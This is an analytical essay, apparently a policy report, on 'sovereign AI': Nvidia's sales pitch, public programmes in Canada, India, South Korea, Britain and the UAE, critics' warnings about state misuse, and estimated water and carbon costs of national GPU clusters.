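Kress raised the phrase "circular financing" herself when she discussed Nvidia's much larger support for the leading AI companies, in which it had invested nearly $50 billion. She answered that demand is strong and that Nvidia's systems can be redeployed to other customers if one fails. This is reasonable when a single customer gets into trouble, but less so if demand falls everywhere at once. It also applies less well to sovereign AI, because a data centre that a country has set aside for its own use is less useful as collateral if nobody else can rent it.

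The evidence on demand is mixed. Basu reported in October that the shares and bonds of CoreWeave and other neoclouds had plunged, and suggested that sales to governments could shore up Nvidia if those customers faltered. But the sovereign business itself runs mainly through neoclouds, so it may offer less protection. AlphaSense, however, reports that in November Nvidia's management described its chips as fully used across every hyperscaler and neocloud it served. Rental prices for one recent model, the B300, had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Full use and rising prices don't indicate a glut, at least not yet.

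### Other sellers, and the comparison with oil

Cloud companies use the word "sovereign" to sell their services, as Nvidia does to sell chips. Microsoft's version is largely about where data is stored. In February 2025 it finished its "EU Data Boundary", which lets European customers keep their data for its main cloud services within the EU and a few neighbouring countries. Yew and colleagues argue that cloud companies have relabelled ordinary privacy and security tools, such as encryption, as "sovereignty controls".

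In 2024, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint against Microsoft. According to noyb, Microsoft avoided requests for information about pupils' data by saying that the school controlled the data and Microsoft only processed it, although the school could not see what Microsoft was doing. If noyb is right, the school was legally responsible for data it had little control over.

Sellers can also pitch sovereignty to buyers who want opposite things. Nvidia offers governments "sovereign AI" as a way to gain control over AI, and has offered companies "self-sovereign AI" to help them deal with government scrutiny. OpenAI used "sovereign AI" to describe Stargate Norway, a data centre project it announced in 2025, while planning to offer spare capacity to users in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. Exporting computing power makes the project look a lot like an ordinary regional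 data centre.

Yew and colleagues compare this with foreign oil companies in the 20th-century Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and hired historians to describe its role in building the nation. The Iraq Petroleum Company had a national name but largely foreign owners. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (now BP) used complicated royalty formulas that turned political disputes over control of the oil into technical disputes over how to calculate payments.

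The comparison with oil is most useful on skills. Oil companies trained local workers, but mostly to operate the companies' own machinery, while engineering and research stayed abroad, so some countries still depended on foreign experts after nationalising their oil. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India as part of its sovereign AI work there. Yew and colleagues want governments to ask whether such training teaches general skills or mainly how to use one company's tools. A government could probably find this out fairly easily before signing an agreement.

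Huang called data a natural resource, which suggests a comparison with oil. Iranians complained that foreigners refined their oil and sold it back to them, and Huang warned that something similar would happen with AI.

The analogy's main limit is that oil companies came to buy or extract something already in the ground, whereas AI companies come to sell. Yew and colleagues discuss this difference and reply that AI companies may be extracting things too, such as their users' data, or land and electricity. Another difference makes the AI buyer's position look worse: a country that nationalised its oil fields kept the oil, but one that nationalised a data centre would soon need new chips from abroad.

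### How much weight to give the seller

None of this refutes Huang's premises. Companies often sell useful things, and a government that worries about losing access to foreign AI would do so even if Nvidia had never promoted sovereign AI.

Nvidia gains when a country builds an AI factory, whether or not the country needs one, so its chief executive had good reason to recommend one in either case. A finance ministry therefore learns very little from his recommendation. It would learn more from people who lose money if the project fails, such as lenders. Nvidia's guarantees to lenders are somewhat regrettable, partly because they weaken this independent check on whether anyone wants the capacity.

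The step from "our language should be in the models" to "we should build a data centre" probably deserves the most scrutiny, because it has the least support and earns Nvidia the most. A government could test it by pricing an adapted open-weight model on rented machines before asking for a quote on an AI factory. If it expects a foreign supplier to cut it off one day, it might still choose the factory as insurance, but it should then want to know how likely the cutoff is and how long the chips would last afterwards.

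## What governments did with the phrase

The United Arab Emirates, India, Canada, Britain and South Korea have all put public money into what they call sovereign AI, but they have spent it on different things. Canada mostly pays for compute. India pays for compute and for models in Indian languages. South Korea runs a contest between model builders, Britain wants a stake in British companies, and the UAE is building a very large data centre campus with American partners.

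### Canada

Canada has left the clearest written record. On 7 April 2024 Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, promised C$2 billion for computing power. The Logic (2024) reported that the plan included a "sovereign compute strategy" to secure domestic capacity in the longer term.

Shortly before, in February, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had signed a letter of intent with Nvidia to boost computing power, according to CKPG Today's *Canada signs letter of intent with AI giant Nvidia during CEO's Toronto trip* (2024). Neither side revealed what was in the letter. Huang said Champagne wanted his support so that Canada could build its own infrastructure, and Nvidia listed Canada among the countries discussing "sovereign AI capabilities".

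That isn't evidence that Nvidia wrote the policy, and Canada had its own reasons for wanting compute. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada cited figures that put the country behind China and the rest of the G7. In June 2024 the Government of Canada published a consultation paper that cited spending by the EU, Britain and France, and said that small firms could not outbid large ones for compute. The paper did not mention Nvidia.

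The government launched the strategy in December 2024, in a release headed *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*. The strategy provides up to C$700 million to encourage commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, and up to C$300 million to help companies pay for compute, according to the government's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* page. The main public supercomputer must be "Canadian-owned and located", a requirement that covers the tests of location and ownership but sets no condition on the chips.

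The Canadian government did not open applications to build the supercomputer until 15 April 2026, two years after Trudeau's announcement. It did so with the release *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*.

Subsidies have moved faster. By 26 November 2026 the government had committed more than C$118 million to 89 companies, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund* (2026). Demand had far exceeded the original C$300 million, so the government added C$700 million. It also raised its share of the bill from 67% to 80% for companies using a Canadian-owned provider and kept it at 50% for those using a foreign one.

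The subsidy strongly favours Canadian providers. A start-up with a C$1 million compute bill would pay C$200,000 itself if the provider was Canadian and C$500,000 if it was foreign. A Canadian provider could therefore charge nearly two and a half times the foreign price and still be cheaper for the customer. This may be a sensible way to build a domestic industry, but some of the subsidy could end up as higher prices. Since the rule depends on who owns the provider, a Canadian company that rents out Nvidia chips can presumably qualify.

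The November 2026 budget went further and promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) compares this with about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity in all of Canada today. The 500 megawatts would be only about 9% of the 5.5 gigawatts that the government thinks commercial users will need by 2030.

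The Canadian government plans to use "backstops and offtake agreements", meaning guarantees and advance commitments to buy a data centre's output. Data centre developers prefer to sell to large foreign firms with good credit, which crowds out small Canadian firms. A guarantee would fix that, but Canadian taxpayers would then take on roughly the same risk that Nvidia does with neoclouds.

### India and South Korea

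India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, saying it would build domestic capacity to ensure the country's "tech sovereignty". Singh and Sengupta put the budget at Rs 10,000 crore, or about $1.14 billion. The mission subsidises access to 34,381 GPUs at 14 cloud providers, according to Syed and colleagues, and users pay Rs 65 (about 74 US cents) per GPU-hour. The mission doesn't own most of these machines.

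The best-known result is Sarvam, a private company whose models Singh and Sengupta call India's first sovereign large language models. Syed and colleagues report that Sarvam trained two of them, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for roughly $30 million. A small country might expect a lower cost from Huang's phrase "not that costly", though $30 million is around a tenth of what a leading model costs. Tarre writes that Nvidia presents Sarvam as a platform for government and business services in all 22 of India's official languages.

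Other parts of India's effort are older. Bhashini, a government translation platform that Singh and Sengupta count as part of the same push, began in 2022, before Huang first mentioned sovereign AI to investors. India's separate chipmaking programme is also older, and much larger, at Rs 76,000 crore (roughly $9.1 billion). Even if that programme went well, India would still depend on imported AI chips for years.

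South Korea also started with a general spending plan. In April 2024 its government announced three years of AI spending, which the Asia Pacific Foundation put at C$9.4 billion. Dale describes a plan of about the same size, $7 billion, with a separate fund for companies that make AI chips. South Korea is unusual among the five in having large chipmakers, such as Samsung, but its model builders still train mostly on Nvidia's GPUs.

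In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, for a national competition to build general-purpose models from scratch, with state help on compute and data. The competition's Korean title uses a word closer to "independent", which English-language coverage usually translates as "sovereign". Ha Jung-woo, President Lee Jae-myung's senior secretary for AI, championed the effort. He had previously run AI research at Naver, where he promoted sovereign AI.

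In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams, including Naver's. Naver's model had reused a trained component from Qwen, the open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry decided that the model therefore failed the independence requirement.

This is the strictest official test of a sovereign model in any of the five countries. It is also slightly odd, because it ruled out a component that Alibaba could not take back but allowed Nvidia chips. The ministry was testing whether Korean engineers could build every part of a model themselves. That makes sense as industrial policy, but it is a weaker test of whether Korean services would keep running in a crisis.

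### Britain and the UAE

The British government's 50-point AI action plan of January 2025 ended by recommending a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would work with private companies to give Britain as large a stake as possible in advanced AI. The government later promised the unit up to £500 million. "Sovereign" here mostly means having important AI companies in Britain, so the unit could succeed without owning any data centres.

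Britain pays for compute as well. Dale reports that in mid-2025 the government pledged £2 billion for its AI strategy, including £1 billion for compute by 2030, and another £750 million for a supercomputer. Huang had criticised the country's lack of infrastructure in a speech days earlier, but the action plan had already included compute and the sovereign AI unit five months before that speech. The new money also partly reversed cuts that the same government had made to its predecessor's plans.

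Britain's concrete example is Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with about 5,000 Nvidia GPUs. It comes from a national computing programme that began in 2023, so it is better described as an older project that fits the new label than as a product of the sovereign AI unit. Foreign companies account for much of the rest of the building boom. Dale lists a $13 billion data centre planned by the American investor Blackstone and $5 billion from Oracle, alongside smaller plans from British companies such as Nscale.

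The UAE is the only one of the five governments to have publicly tied its policy to Nvidia's pitch. Its minister for AI endorsed Huang's vision on stage in February 2024. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had already released Falcon-40B in mid-2023, and the model briefly topped a widely watched ranking of open models. The institute has since added a version for Arabic.

After 2024, the infrastructure grew and more Americans became involved in it. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, set aside AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) for its 2025–2027 digital strategy. Singh and Sengupta summarize the aim as a fully "AI-native" government on a sovereign cloud, with Microsoft and the local company Core42 as partners. Microsoft has also invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati AI group that owns Core42.

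The biggest project is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. Dale reports a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could receive 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE would get far more compute than the other four could expect, and the US government would have a say in nearly all of it.

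| Government | Early official wording | Public money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Minister endorses Nvidia's vision, February 2024 | AED 13 billion for Abu Dhabi's digital strategy | Falcon models, begun before the phrase spread |
| India | "Tech sovereignty", March 2024 | About Rs 10,000 crore | 34,381 subsidised GPUs and the Sarvam models |
| Canada | "Sovereign compute strategy", April 2024 | C$2 billion, plus C$700 million in 2026 | C$118 million committed to 89 companies |
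| Britain | "UK Sovereign AI", January 2025 | Up to £500 million for the unit, more for compute | Isambard-AI, begun before the unit |
| South Korea | Competition for "independent" models, 2025 | About $7 billion for AI in general | Five teams cut to three in January 2026 |

The sums aren't directly comparable because some cover one programme, others cover a government's whole AI budget, and a promise to guarantee a data centre's income may never cost anything. The results also differ in kind. For example, India's GPUs are available to rent, while Canada's C$118 million has been committed to companies that haven't yet spent all of it.

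### The reasons governments give

Security of supply has become the most prominent reason for sovereign AI, at least in Canada. In 2024 the government wrote mainly about growth and competitiveness. Its *What We Heard Report* on the consultation mentions "supply chain resilience", but as one benefit among several. By June 2026, in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government was calling its reliance on foreign clouds "a strategic exposure Canada cannot afford to leave in place". Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* quotes Prime Minister Mark Carney's warning that AI "could be weaponised against us" if the country kept depending on technology it did not own.

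In the same strategy, though, the government says it will "build-partner-buy", meaning it will build key capabilities at home where it can and otherwise work with allies or buy what is on the market. It expects the large American cloud companies to supply much of the compute Canada needs, and it welcomes their investment. It also names talent, compute and data as the three foundations of AI sovereignty. Canada has funded AI talent since 2017, so the government is now presenting an older and fairly successful research policy as part of "sovereign" AI.

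Language matters to all five to some degree. India's case is the most practical, since a farmer who speaks only Telugu can't use a public service that works only in English. Canada promises that AI systems inside government will work equally well in English and French. It could meet this goal by testing whatever it buys, and doesn't obviously need a Canadian data centre to do so.

Governments differ in which foreign providers they distrust. Dale reports that Naver planned to sell customised models to governments worried about American control of their data, so a company that supplies sovereign AI at home can be a foreign supplier elsewhere. Taiwan is building its own model to counter Chinese influence. In the UAE, the objection to Chinese technology came largely from Washington, which supported Microsoft's investment in G42 because it pushed out the Chinese company Huawei. Malaysia announced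 a national AI system on Huawei chips in May 2025 and withdrew the plan after American pressure.

### The Digital Forensic Research Lab's warning

Some critics worry more about what governments will do with sovereign AI than about whether it will work. A July 2024 essay by five researchers for the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, describes three "sovereignty traps".

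The first concerns cooperation. Engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments managed the internet together as it grew. China has spent years trying to move decisions about it into bodies where only governments vote, and the DFRLab researchers fear that democracies will help China do this if they adopt the language of sovereignty for AI. They also worry that governments will restrict the flow of data across borders, which would make AI worse and less open.

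The second trap is that the state becomes the only guarantor of people's rights. A government that treats data as a national resource might increase surveillance to collect more of it. It would also decide which texts and pictures represent the nation, and the researchers expect this to disadvantage minorities.

The third is that governments could turn the models against their own citizens. A model trained on material that favours autocratic views could flag opposition parties or journalists as threats, and a government could use the prestige of a national project to push its own ideology. The researchers' main example is China, where the authorities already censor the output of domestic models.

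The essay itself contains part of the reply. The researchers accept that fears of an American shutdown are real, and that countries outside the rich world have good reason to want to be more than data suppliers and customers. The loss of access to Anthropic's newest models for 19 days in June 2026 has since strengthened both points. The researchers also note that countries can pursue sovereign AI by buying chips, training models or building data sets, and that their essay concentrates on data. The five programmes above mostly subsidise compute and models, so the first trap applies to them only loosely. It applies more closely to Bangladesh, where a draft national policy would require health, biometric, financial and security data to stay in the country.

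A government that invests in its own supercomputer can still sign treaties and cooperate with other countries. Canada's 2024 consultation paper listed international collaboration among its guiding principles.

The third trap is harder to answer. Carney and the DFRLab researchers both talk about weaponised AI, but Carney means its use by a foreign power and they mean its use by the government at home. A national model protects against foreign misuse but may make domestic misuse easier. Among the five, the worry applies most obviously to the UAE, which does not allow political parties. Falcon's open weights help somewhat, because outsiders can test the published model for bias, but they can't see how an agency uses a private copy. Democracies aren't exempt, as South Korea's complaint about GPT-4 and Dokdo suggests. Most abuses will probably be this mild, and publishing a state-backed model's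 training data and the instructions it is given would make them easier to catch.

### Water, power and emissions

Data centres also use water and electricity that people need for other things. In a July 2026 study, Syed and colleagues estimated sovereign AI's use of both in the Global South, a term they use broadly enough to include the UAE. They modelled what the same hypothetical cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs would consume in a year in the UAE, Bangladesh, India and Kenya.

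The computers draw 1.31 megawatts. The researchers estimated water use by multiplying the computers' annual energy use by the litres that evaporative cooling uses per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for climate. To estimate carbon emissions, they multiplied the same energy use by 1.8, to cover cooling and other losses in a less efficient building, and then by the national grid's emissions per megawatt-hour. For Bangladesh, this gives about 20,600 megawatt-hours a year at 0.696 tonnes of CO₂ each, or 14,330 tonnes.

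| Country | Water per year (million litres) | CO₂ per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| UAE | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

Kenya ranks well on carbon because its grid runs mostly on geothermal, hydro and wind power. The same computation in Sweden would emit only 412 tonnes. Syed and colleagues call their results order-of-magnitude estimates, but the grids differ so much that the carbon ranking would stay the same under any reasonable change in the other assumptions.

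How alarming the totals are depends heavily on what they are compared with. The researchers compare the UAE cluster's water use with the needs of 940 people, which assumes about 100 litres per person per day. They also report that people in the UAE use more than 500 litres a day, and at that rate the same water would supply fewer than 190 residents. In India, all 34,381 of the mission's GPUs would use about 770 million litres a year at the study's rate, or about half a percent of the roughly 150 billion litres that Indian data centres used in 2024.

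The campus that will house Stargate UAE could reach 5 gigawatts. If all of it used the same cooling, it would need about 73 billion litres of water a year, as much as 400,000 residents use. The UAE gets 42% of its drinking water from desalination, which takes energy and so adds to emissions.

Better engineering can solve much of the water problem. Immersion cooling, which submerges the computers in a special liquid, would cut the UAE cluster's modelled water use by 98.3%, to 0.57 million litres, but it would do little about emissions, which depend on the grid. Canada's government responds to such concerns by pointing to its cold climate, an advantage Bangladesh lacks, and to a grid that is more than 83% renewable or low-emission. In *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*, Hemmadi (2026) reports that 23 signatories, including Google, Meta and Bell, have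 promised Ottawa that their data centres won't raise power prices or waste water.

Syed and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, protect the environment and keep water and power affordable all at once. They call this a trilemma, but four cases can't establish it. Kenya comes close to achieving the last two, and its shortage of compute probably has as much to do with money as with physical limits. A rich country with a clean grid might manage all three reasonably well, though almost no country would meet the standard set by "maximise".

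Syed and colleagues' practical advice is more convincing. They estimate that training a leading model on 25,000 GPUs for 90 days takes 68,850 megawatt-hours, while adapting an existing one on eight GPUs for a week takes 1.7 megawatt-hours, a ratio of about 40,000 to 1. The comparison leaves out the energy used to train the original model, but it is the right one for a government choosing what to do next, because that model exists whatever Bangladesh decides. For countries that do need more compute, they suggest sharing regional data centres on clean grids, as the African Union proposes. A country that relied on a shared centre would give up having the machines on its own soil, and would have to trust a neighbour instead of an American company.
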